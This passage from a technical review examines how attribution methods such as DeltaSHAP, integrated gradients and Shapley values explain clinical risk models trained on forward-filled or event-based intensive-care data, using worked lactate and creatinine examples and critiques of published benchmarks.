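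The two methods shared 39 of their top 50 variables. Otherwise, the evidence for the explanations is their clinical plausibility. Of the 15 variables that stood out most in children with sepsis, 13 matched what clinicians would expect, though Ho and colleagues note that this may partly reflect which treatments these children receive. They did not test whether the highlighted entries affected the predictions more than other entries did.

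#### What differences leave out

Like the trauma study's "nonzero" rule, taking differences can mistake a measurement for a gap when a new test confirms the old result. If the laboratory had measured lactate again at hour 6 and found 3, the differences would be the same as if nobody had drawn blood. Adding up the importance within each filled run would instead give 1.5 to the hour 5 result and 3 to the confirmation at hour 6.

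Erasing an early difference also shifts every later value. Without the difference of 2, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the hour 5 result changes from 3 to 1, a value no laboratory reported. Erasing a difference can even produce a negative dose. If a treatment's dose goes from 0 to 0.5 and back to 0, the differences are +0.5 and −0.5, and erasing only the first leaves a dose of −0.5 after the treatment stops.

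### Explaining changes in the prediction

A clinician who gets an alert often wants to know why the risk has just gone up. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019) describes an early attempt to answer this. Its system compared each patient's risk 12 hours after admission with updates every two hours until hour 24. It raised an alert if the risk had grown by at least half and reached 0.2. The study selected only patients with at least 40 new events, since a doctor could look through a shorter list without help. The explanations and alerts came from different models, so the explanations may not describe what triggered the alerts.

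Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, explain the alerting model itself and give scores only to variables that staff have just measured. The method starts with the difference

$$\Delta=f(X_{T-W+1:T})-f(X_{T-W+1:T}\setminus X_T),$$

where $X_{T-W+1:T}$ is the window of the last $W$ hours and $\setminus X_T$ means that the method removes the measurements from the latest hour. For the recurrent network in the study, it fills the empty cells forward, as the preparation of the data does.

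The players are the variables with a new measurement. For a set $S$ of them, $v(S)$ is the change in the prediction when only those measurements arrive. DeltaSHAP draws $N$ random orders, 25 by default, and averages what each variable adds:

$$\hat\phi_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_{\pi,j}\cup\{j\})-v(S_{\pi,j})\big],\qquad \phi_j=\hat\phi_j\,\frac{\Delta}{\sum_k\hat\phi_k}.$$

The set $S_{\pi,j}$ contains the variables that come before $j$ in the order $\pi$. This is the procedure with one player per measurement, restricted to the latest hour.

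The second formula rescales the scores to add up to $\Delta$, which Kim and colleagues present as a correction for sampling error. This should change nothing apart from rounding, because the scores already add up to $\Delta$. Each order starts with no new measurements and ends with all of them, so the changes from adding them sum to $\Delta$, and averaging over orders preserves that sum. Rescaling can't remove the sampling error in the individual scores.

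#### How DeltaSHAP performed

Kim and colleagues compared DeltaSHAP with eight other methods on predicting death within 24 hours in MIMIC-III and sepsis within 12 hours in the PhysioNet data. They removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring variables from the latest hour, forward-filled the gaps, and measured how much the prediction, the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve changed. The figures below are averages multiplied by 10,000. "Sampled occlusion" replaces a value with draws from the training data.

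| Removed variables and quantity | MIMIC-III: DeltaSHAP | MIMIC-III: best rival | PhysioNet: DeltaSHAP | PhysioNet: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring (more is better): prediction | 22.6 | 14.0 (DeepLIFT) | 3.68 | 3.27 (sampled occlusion) |
| Highest-scoring: ROC area | 395 | 408 (FIT) | 219 | 209 (FIT) |
| Highest-scoring: precision-recall area | 1,558 | 1,408 (integrated gradients) | 22.5 | 24.2 (sampled occlusion) |
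| Lowest-scoring (less is better): prediction | 3.04 | 14.1 (occlusion) | 0.89 | 1.03 (sampled occlusion) |
| Lowest-scoring: ROC area | 65 | 85 (FIT) | 8.5 | 24.6 (sampled occlusion) |
| Lowest-scoring: precision-recall area | 243 | 421 (integrated gradients) | 0.25 | 1.43 (sampled occlusion) |

DeltaSHAP ranked first in 10 of the 12 comparisons. It came fourth on the ROC measure in MIMIC-III, behind FIT, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and third on the precision-recall measure in PhysioNet, behind sampled occlusion and FIT. So the paper's statement that it "consistently outperforms all baselines" is too strong.

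The test removes values by forward filling, as DeltaSHAP does. When Kim and colleagues replaced forward filling with zeros in DeltaSHAP, its result for the prediction in MIMIC-III fell from 22.6 to 8.5, below six of the eight methods compared with it. Much of DeltaSHAP's lead therefore depends on removing values the same way the test does.

DeltaSHAP may have a further advantage because it scores only new measurements, and Kim and colleagues don't report limiting the rival methods in the same way. Suppose a patient has 32 variables, 8 of them measured in the latest hour. The first test removes the 2 highest-ranked values, a quarter of the number measured. If a rival method ranks two copied laboratory values highest, the test replaces each copy with the same number, and the prediction doesn't change.

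The other test removes the 26 lowest-scoring variables, enough to cover the 24 unmeasured ones and 2 measured ones. DeltaSHAP gives the 24 copied values a score of zero, so they rank at the bottom, and removing them doesn't change the prediction. A method that gives copies nonzero scores pushes real measurements into the bottom 26, and removing those does change the prediction. In MIMIC-III, removing the variables that integrated gradients scored lowest moved the prediction slightly more (14.5) than removing those it scored highest (13.5). We would expect this if many of its high scores belonged to copies, although the lowest-scoring test also removes more variables.

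Penalising methods for assigning importance to forward-filled copies is reasonable if the goal is to explain new measurements. But the comparison then mixes whether a method ignores copies with whether it ranks real measurements well. Setting every competing method's scores to zero wherever a variable was not measured, before running the test, would separate the two.

The speed advantage is also uncertain. In the main results, DeltaSHAP takes 0.02 seconds per batch and the fastest rivals take 0.03. In a second table, DeltaSHAP takes 0.05 seconds with the same default setting, which would make it slower than three rivals. Either time is short enough for hourly updates.

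#### When the risk rises without a new measurement

Kim and colleagues describe $\Delta$ as the change in the prediction between consecutive hours, but their formula compares two versions of the same hour. The description and the formula agree only if the passage of time has no effect on the prediction. Time does affect the prediction in the lactate example, because every hour adds another copy and halves the weight of everything before it.

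| Hour | Score | Rise since the previous hour | Credited by DeltaSHAP | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4.875 | 1.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 5.4375 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.5625 |

Between hours 5 and 6, the score rises by 0.5625 with no new measurement. There is nothing to remove, so $\Delta$ is zero and DeltaSHAP would give no variable any credit, even if the rise set off an alarm. Over the six hours, DeltaSHAP would account for 3 of the 5.4375 points.

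Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss delayed effects of earlier measurements. The left-over column is easy to calculate, and a display could show it as "no new measurement: +0.56". This would also alert developers if a model's risk estimates rise just because a value gets older.

*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, covers delayed effects. It explicitly describes how standard methods give high scores to the latest values when all of them are forward-filled, because models emphasise recent input. The accompanying figure is an illustration and does not show a real model's output.

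For a complete method with a fixed baseline, such as integrated gradients, Kim and colleagues show that the rise in the model's output from one hour to the next splits exactly into three parts: the scores of the newest cells, the changes in the scores of older cells, and the scores lost when cells drop out of the window. From hour 5 to hour 6, these are +3, −2.4375 and 0, which add up to the full rise of 0.5625. However, the +3 is the score of the copied value at hour 6.

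Adding up the scores in each filled run at each hour and then subtracting the totals gives a better answer. The total for the hour 5 result rises from 3 to 4.5, and the total for the hour 1 result falls from 1.875 to 0.9375. The rise in the prediction is then explained by +1.5 from the hour 5 result, as the model gives it more weight, and −0.94 from the hour 1 result, as its influence fades. This works because integrated gradients scores can be subtracted. For methods without that property, subtraction can fail badly. With Dynamask, Kim and colleagues got a test score of 0.14 by subtracting two separate maps, compared with 11.72 when the method explained the difference in predictions directly.

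They also propose a version of integrated gradients called SWING, which uses earlier windows of the same patient as baselines instead of zeros. Removing the 50 highest-scoring points in MIMIC-III changed the prediction more with SWING (23.9) than with WinIT (19.6) or ordinary integrated gradients (13.4). SWING doesn't use the observation mask, and the test doesn't check how much of the importance it assigns falls on measured cells.

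### Which question each procedure answers

| Procedure | Hour 1 result | Hour 5 result | Total | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide filled cells | 0.06 (4%) | 1.5 (96%) | 1.56 | How much did the model use the cell in the hour of the test? |
| Add up filled runs | 0.94 (17.2%) | 4.5 (82.8%) | 5.44 | How much did this result matter compared with an average one? |
| One player per measurement, with deletion | 2.44 (44.8%) | 3 (55.2%) | 5.44 | How much did having this test add, whichever other tests were available? |
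| Differences in the input | 3.94 (72.4%) | 1.5 (27.6%) | 5.44 | How much did each change from the previous value matter? |
| DeltaSHAP, at each result's arrival | 2 (66.7%) | 1 (33.3%) | 3 | How far did the new result move the prediction at once? |

The three complete procedures are more closely related than their shares suggest. Adding the tests to an empty record in chronological order gives 3.94 and 1.5, the same split as differences. Starting with the latest test gives 0.94 and 4.5, the same split as filled runs. Using measurements as players averages the two orders. The procedures therefore differ in how they divide the credit for hours 5 and 6, when the new result replaced an old one that was already high. With differences, the old result gets credit for the first 2 points of lactate in those hours, and the new one gets credit only for the rise. With filled runs, the new result gets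 all the credit for those hours.

This exact relationship holds for weighted sums. In a model where variables interact, the order of the other measurements matters too, and the three splits can differ in other ways.

If a doctor doubts the hour 5 sample, the filled run gives the effect of replacing it with an average result (4.5), and the difference gives the effect of withdrawing the result (1.5). If a doctor asks why the patient's risk has risen since hour 4, neither figure is enough, because part of the rise comes from the passage of time. Hiding filled cells answers none of these questions, but it does show a developer how the model treats a value in the hour when it arrives. Attributions shown this way should include a note of how much importance was removed.

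## Models that read measurements directly or know the age of a value

The procedures so far explain a model already trained on a filled grid. The alternative is to change the model so that it either discounts a filled value as the value ages or receives only the measurements.

### Discounting old values

Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, objected that forward filling doesn't let a network distinguish measured values from filled ones. Their model, GRU-D, extends the gated recurrent unit, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM. For each variable it computes a decay factor

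$$\gamma_t=\exp\{-\max(0,\;w\,\delta_t+b)\},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the time since the last measurement and training sets $w$ and $b$. GRU-D then fills a gap with a mixture of the last measurement $x_s$ and the variable's mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\tilde{x}_t=\gamma_t\,x_s+(1-\gamma_t)\,\bar{x}.$$

The reasoning is that the body tends to return to its usual state, so an old result is a worse guide to the present than the average. In standardised data, the filled value is $\gamma_t x_s$.

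Suppose $\gamma_t$ halves every hour in the lactate example. The row 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 becomes 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 3, 1.5, and the score falls from 5.44 to 3.25. Even with this steep decay, 51.9% of the importance is still in hours without a test, down from 71.3%, because discounting makes a copy smaller but doesn't move its score back to the measurement. Adding up the scores in each filled run still works for integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, since every filled cell is a fixed multiple of the measurement. The hour 5 result then gets 92.3% of the importance.

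The software also affects which cells receive attribution scores. If a separate program carries the last value forward before passing the table to GRU-D, the copies are inputs and receive scores. If GRU-D does the copying itself, an attribution method can trace the effect back to the measured cell without an extra step.

GRU-D has a second decay, which shrinks the network's memory before each update. It combines the elapsed times of all variables, so a long gap between lactate tests can weaken the memory of an early blood pressure reading. The reading's attribution score would then fall because nobody repeated the lactate test.

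A model that is given the age of a value may still not discount old values. Che and colleagues plotted the decay factors that GRU-D learned for 33 variables, and most hardly changed between 0 and 24 hours. Only a few variables, such as arterial pH and temperature, had a large decay.

#### The weight in the COMPOSER sepsis model

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, use a simpler discount. Their model, COMPOSER, predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours ahead. It carries old values forward, standardises them and multiplies each one by

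$$f(\delta,\alpha)=2\left(1-\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha^2\delta/24)}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the number of hours since the measurement. Training sets a separate $\alpha$ for each variable, starting from 1. The table applies the weight to a lactate 3 standard deviations above the mean.

| Hours since measurement | Weight, α = 1 | Lactate input, α = 1 | Weight, α = 2 | Lactate input, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
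| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 2.63 | 0.54 | 1.61 |
| 24 | 0.54 | 1.61 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The weight falls to one half after $26.4/\alpha^2$ hours, which is about a day for $\alpha=1$ and 6.6 hours for $\alpha=2$. If the rest of the network applied a fixed weight to lactate, its attribution would shrink by the same factor, so with $\alpha=1$ a day-old result would receive 46% less attribution than a new one. In a real network the factor is only approximate, because the response to lactate can depend on its size and on the other inputs. Reassuring results shrink too, so with $\alpha=1$ a day-old lactate of −1 enters as −0.54.

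COMPOSER makes each prediction from one row of current values and their recent trends, so attribution isn't split between a copied value and its earlier copies. Shashikumar and colleagues also show heatmaps that place successive predictions from the 12 hours before sepsis side by side. An old lactate result can appear in every column until the next test, though it should fade from one hour to the next.

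GRU-D can learn more from staff behaviour than Shashikumar and colleagues' model because it receives the observation mask directly. They designed their weight to stop the network from exploiting how often staff measure sicker patients, which varies between hospitals. With $\alpha=1$, a day-old lactate of 3 and a new lactate of 1.61 produce the same input.

In a second hospital's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary network with the same number of inputs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight, because COMPOSER also makes no prediction when a patient's data look unlike its training data.

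### Lists of measurements

An event-based model takes a list of entries, each with a time, a variable and a value, so there is no grid to fill. The lactate example becomes two entries, (1, lactate, 2) and (5, lactate, 3), with no entry for hour 6. Any attribution score for an entry is therefore a score for an actual measurement.

*Set Functions for Time Series* (2019) introduced SeFT, a model of this kind that treats the record as a set of observations and learns an attention weight for each. The order of the observations doesn't matter, because each one includes its own time. Tipirneni and Reddy (2021) introduced STraTS in *Self-Supervised Transformer for Sparse and Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Clinical Time-Series*. It processes the observations with a transformer, so the representation of each one can depend on all the others.

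Graph models also take in single observations, but their scores don't always correspond to one measurement. *Graph-Guided Network for Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Time Series* (Zhang, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2021) describes Raindrop, a model that passes signals from a new reading to related variables unmeasured at that time and estimates an internal representation for them. A score for one of these representations, like a score for an imputed value, would be attached to an estimate rather than a measurement.

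The event-graph model in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) does not impute values. Each observation is a link between the patient and a variable, and unmeasured variables are absent from the graph. But each variable also has six summary inputs: the last value, mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and count. A lactate result can affect the prediction through its own link and all six summaries, so its effect is spread over several attribution scores.

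### A transformer that forecasts creatinine

Gille, Altares and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariable Serum Creatinine Forecasting for Acute Kidney Injury Detection*, provide a complete example of an event-based model with explanations. Their model, T-MITS, forecasts a patient's next creatinine result, which rises when the kidneys fail. It works in three steps:

1. Small neural networks turn the time and value of each entry into vectors, a lookup table supplies a vector for the variable, and another network merges the three.
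2. A transformer updates each entry's vector using the other entries.
3. The model forms a weighted sum of the entries, adds the patient's age and sex, and outputs the forecast.

Gille and colleagues explain a forecast with Shapley values, which they estimate by removing entries from the list and recording how the forecast changes. This resembles the earlier procedure with one player per measurement, except that there is no filling code to rerun. They argue that removing an entry introduces no artefacts. Removal does avoid invented values, but the shortened record can still be unrealistic, as it can after deleting and refilling.

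With 29 variables chosen by intensive-care specialists, most of the importance went to earlier creatinine results and blood urea nitrogen, another substance that the kidneys remove. This makes clinical sense. With 206 variables, the model also used other kidney-related variables, such as the presence of a dialysis catheter.

The median error with 29 variables was 0.043 mg/dL, compared with 0.089 for GRU-D and 0.101 for gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. When creatinine was left out of the 206 inputs, the errors were much closer, at 0.169, 0.180 and 0.191. The comparison doesn't include the simplest forecast, which repeats the last creatinine result. That forecast would be hard to beat, since creatinine often changes little between results.

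Like the hour 1 lactate result, an old creatinine result can get credit because the model would use it if the newer result were missing. Suppose a model forecasts the most recently measured creatinine in a list, or 1.0 if the list is empty, and a patient has results of 1.4 and then 1.8. The forecast is 1.8, which is 0.8 above the forecast for an empty list. The 1.4 result adds 0.4 if it joins the list before the 1.8 result and nothing if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The 1.8 result gets the other 0.6.

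### How often staff measure a variable

Event-based models don't give scores to copies, but real measurements also repeat each other. If the patient in the last example had four creatinine results of 1.8, any one of them would be enough to produce the forecast, and each would get a score of 0.2. If another patient had a single result of 1.8, that result would get 0.8. Frequent testing makes each result look less important, although creatinine has the same total effect in both patients.

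A variable's total attribution can also grow with the number of readings. If a model adds 0.1 to its risk score for every high heart rate in the list, 24 readings add 2.4 for one patient and 6 readings add 0.6 for another, even if both had a high heart rate all day. Each reading has the same importance, but heart rate's total is four times as large for the patient whom staff checked more often.

The choice between a sum and an average can therefore reverse a ranking, as in the earlier comparison of heart rate with lactate. Gille and colleagues combine each variable's contributions across all its entries, while Tipirneni and Reddy rank variables by average score per observation. Gille and colleagues point out that the number of measurements is a poor guide to relevance, because a bedside monitor may record one variable automatically while physicians enter another by hand. An explanation should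 give the total, the number of measurements and the average, so that readers can see which accounts for a high rank.

The latest measurements can also dominate an event-based explanation. Tipirneni and Reddy describe an 85-year-old woman with 380 measurements on her first day in intensive care. The model put her risk of death at 0.94, and she died on the sixth day. Her verbal score on the Glasgow Coma Scale stayed at 1, the lowest value, but the model gave it more and more weight as the day went on. The model assigned these weights to readings that staff had recorded, but a reader could still mistake the rising weight for a worsening condition.

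### Attention weights as explanations

The scores in that case come from I-STraTS, a version of STraTS that Tipirneni and Reddy built to be interpretable. It adds up the entries' vectors $e_i$ using attention weights $\alpha_i$ and applies a set of output weights $w$. The contribution of an entry is

$$c_i=\alpha_i\,(w\cdot e_i).$$

These contributions, together with those of the demographic variables and a constant, add up exactly to the model's output before it is converted to a probability. They don't show how that output would change if a measurement were removed, because the attention weights must sum to one.

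Suppose a record has two entries with equal attention weights of 0.5, and $w\cdot e_i$ is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The contributions are 2 and 0.5, so both entries seem to raise the predicted risk. Without the second entry, the first would have an attention weight of 1 and the output would rise from 2.5 to 4. The second entry therefore lowers the output by 1.5, although its contribution is positive.

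In I-STraTS the attention weight of an entry also depends on the other entries, because the transformer has already combined information from all of them. A high lactate could increase the weight on a platelet count, and the lactate's effect would then be attributed to the platelet count. Uddin and colleagues did not use their model's attention weights as explanations. Removing measurements and rerunning the model shows more directly how much the prediction depends on them, and Yeo and colleagues' autoencoder study tested explanations of STraTS and similar models partly in this way.

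### Event times still reflect ordering habits

A list of times and variables contains the same information as an observation mask, even without the values, and this information can be predictive on its own. In *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations* (Nie, Wu and Kuo, 2026), an XGBoost model that received only missingness indicators from the PhysioNet sepsis data reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.942, about 0.016 below the same method with the original data.

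That figure probably overstates how well ordering habits predict sepsis in advance. Nie and colleagues classified each patient's whole record by whether sepsis occurred at any point, so the indicators could include tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected it.

Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, reports a smaller effect in cardiac intensive care. The full model for predicting deterioration scored 0.816 on 5,049 patients. The 29 inputs that describe only documentation and care scored 0.767 by themselves, but removing them from the full model lowered its score by just 0.007. The physiological inputs could largely replace them, so an attribution method could credit either group, as it can with a value and its indicator.

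In an event-based model, deleting an entry removes both the result and the fact that somebody ordered the test. To isolate the effect of having done the test, an analyst can take the effect of deleting the entry and subtract the effect of replacing the result with an average one.

### Accuracy with and without filling

In published comparisons, event-based models don't consistently predict better, so predictive performance alone is not a clear reason for a hospital to switch to them. The table gives areas under the ROC curve for predicting in-hospital death in the 2012 PhysioNet data, another public set of intensive-care records.

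| Model | Treatment of gaps | Tipirneni and Reddy | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Mean filling, mask and elapsed time | 0.831 | – |
| Transformer | Mean filling | – | 0.826 |
| GRU-D | Decay towards the mean | 0.833 | 0.819 |
| SeFT | List of measurements | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| STraTS | List of measurements | 0.839 | – |
| Raindrop | Graph of measurements | – | 0.828 |
| XGBoost | Four summaries per variable | – | 0.857 |

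SeFT's score differs by 0.093 between the two columns, far more than most models differ within either column. Nie and colleagues took the neural networks' results from an earlier paper, while Tipirneni and Reddy trained every model themselves on half of the labelled data. Differences in training and data splits could therefore easily hide any effect of the input format.

STraTS's lead also depends on pretraining, in which the model first learns to forecast measurements from records without outcome labels. On MIMIC-III, STraTS scored 0.891 with pretraining and 0.881 without it, which is below the mean-filled GRU's 0.886. The interpretable version scored 0.887 with pretraining.

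In recent tests, the strongest alternative to these models is gradient boosting on summaries of each variable. Uddin and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-IV to predict death after the first 48 hours of intensive care. Their event-graph model scored 0.878 to 0.900 in three test periods, which was 0.007 to 0.011 below gradient boosting and slightly above GRU-D. In 205 other hospitals, it was again below gradient boosting, by 0.010. The gradient boosting model used the same six summaries per variable and handled missing values without imputation. Its input contains no runs of copied values, but its "last value" summary, like forward filling, doesn't show how old the value is.

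Results for forecasting laboratory values are more favourable to models built for irregular data, though not to GRU-D. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (Mehdizavareh, Santangelo and colleagues, 2026) used two weeks of results to forecast 13 laboratory variables over the following week. Repeating the last result gave an error of 0.320, as a share of each variable's range. GRU-D did worse, at 0.346, while two newer models for irregular series reached 0.312 and 0.299, and the study's own model reached 0.297. Repeating the last result was most competitive on the first day and got worse quickly afterwards.

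In *Masking the Gaps*, Neog, Daw and colleagues (2025) found that a model without imputation did about as well as, or better than, pipelines that first filled the gaps. Their data included weather records and hand gestures with artificial gaps, so the result may not apply to hospital tests.

Few of these studies compare forward filling with an event list while keeping everything else the same. The closest is the original test of GRU-D, in which GRU-D scored 0.853 for predicting death in MIMIC-III and a similar network with forward-filled values scored 0.825. GRU-D also received the mask and the elapsed times, so the gain may come from that extra information rather than the decay. Forward filling can be a strong choice among filling methods, as Siddappa and colleagues found for hourly sepsis predictions.

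### When to keep a forward-filled model

A hospital whose forward-filled model predicts well should usually try to fix the explanation before replacing the model. Summing the attribution scores over each run of filled values requires only the measurement times and leaves every prediction unchanged. A new model needs new validation and often recalibration. When Uddin and colleagues applied their event-graph model to other hospitals, its predicted risks were too extreme even after recalibration on the original hospital's data. The new model's explanations would still need to be checked for the influence of measurement frequency and test-ordering habits.

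Replacing or retraining the model makes sense when old values distort the prediction itself. In the lactate example, a first result of 3 at hour 6 gives a score of 3. The same result at hour 1, with no later test, fills all six cells and gives 5.91, so the model responds almost twice as strongly to the older result, which no attribution method can correct. If the filled value halved every hour, the old result would contribute 0.56.

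An analyst can test for this fault by moving a patient's only lactate result to an earlier hour, refilling the grid and running the model again. If the predicted risk stays the same or rises as the result gets older, clinicians should judge whether that is reasonable for the variable. It may be for creatinine over a few hours, but it is harder to defend for lactate. If it is not reasonable, the hospital can retrain the same type of model with an age discount before considering an event-based one.
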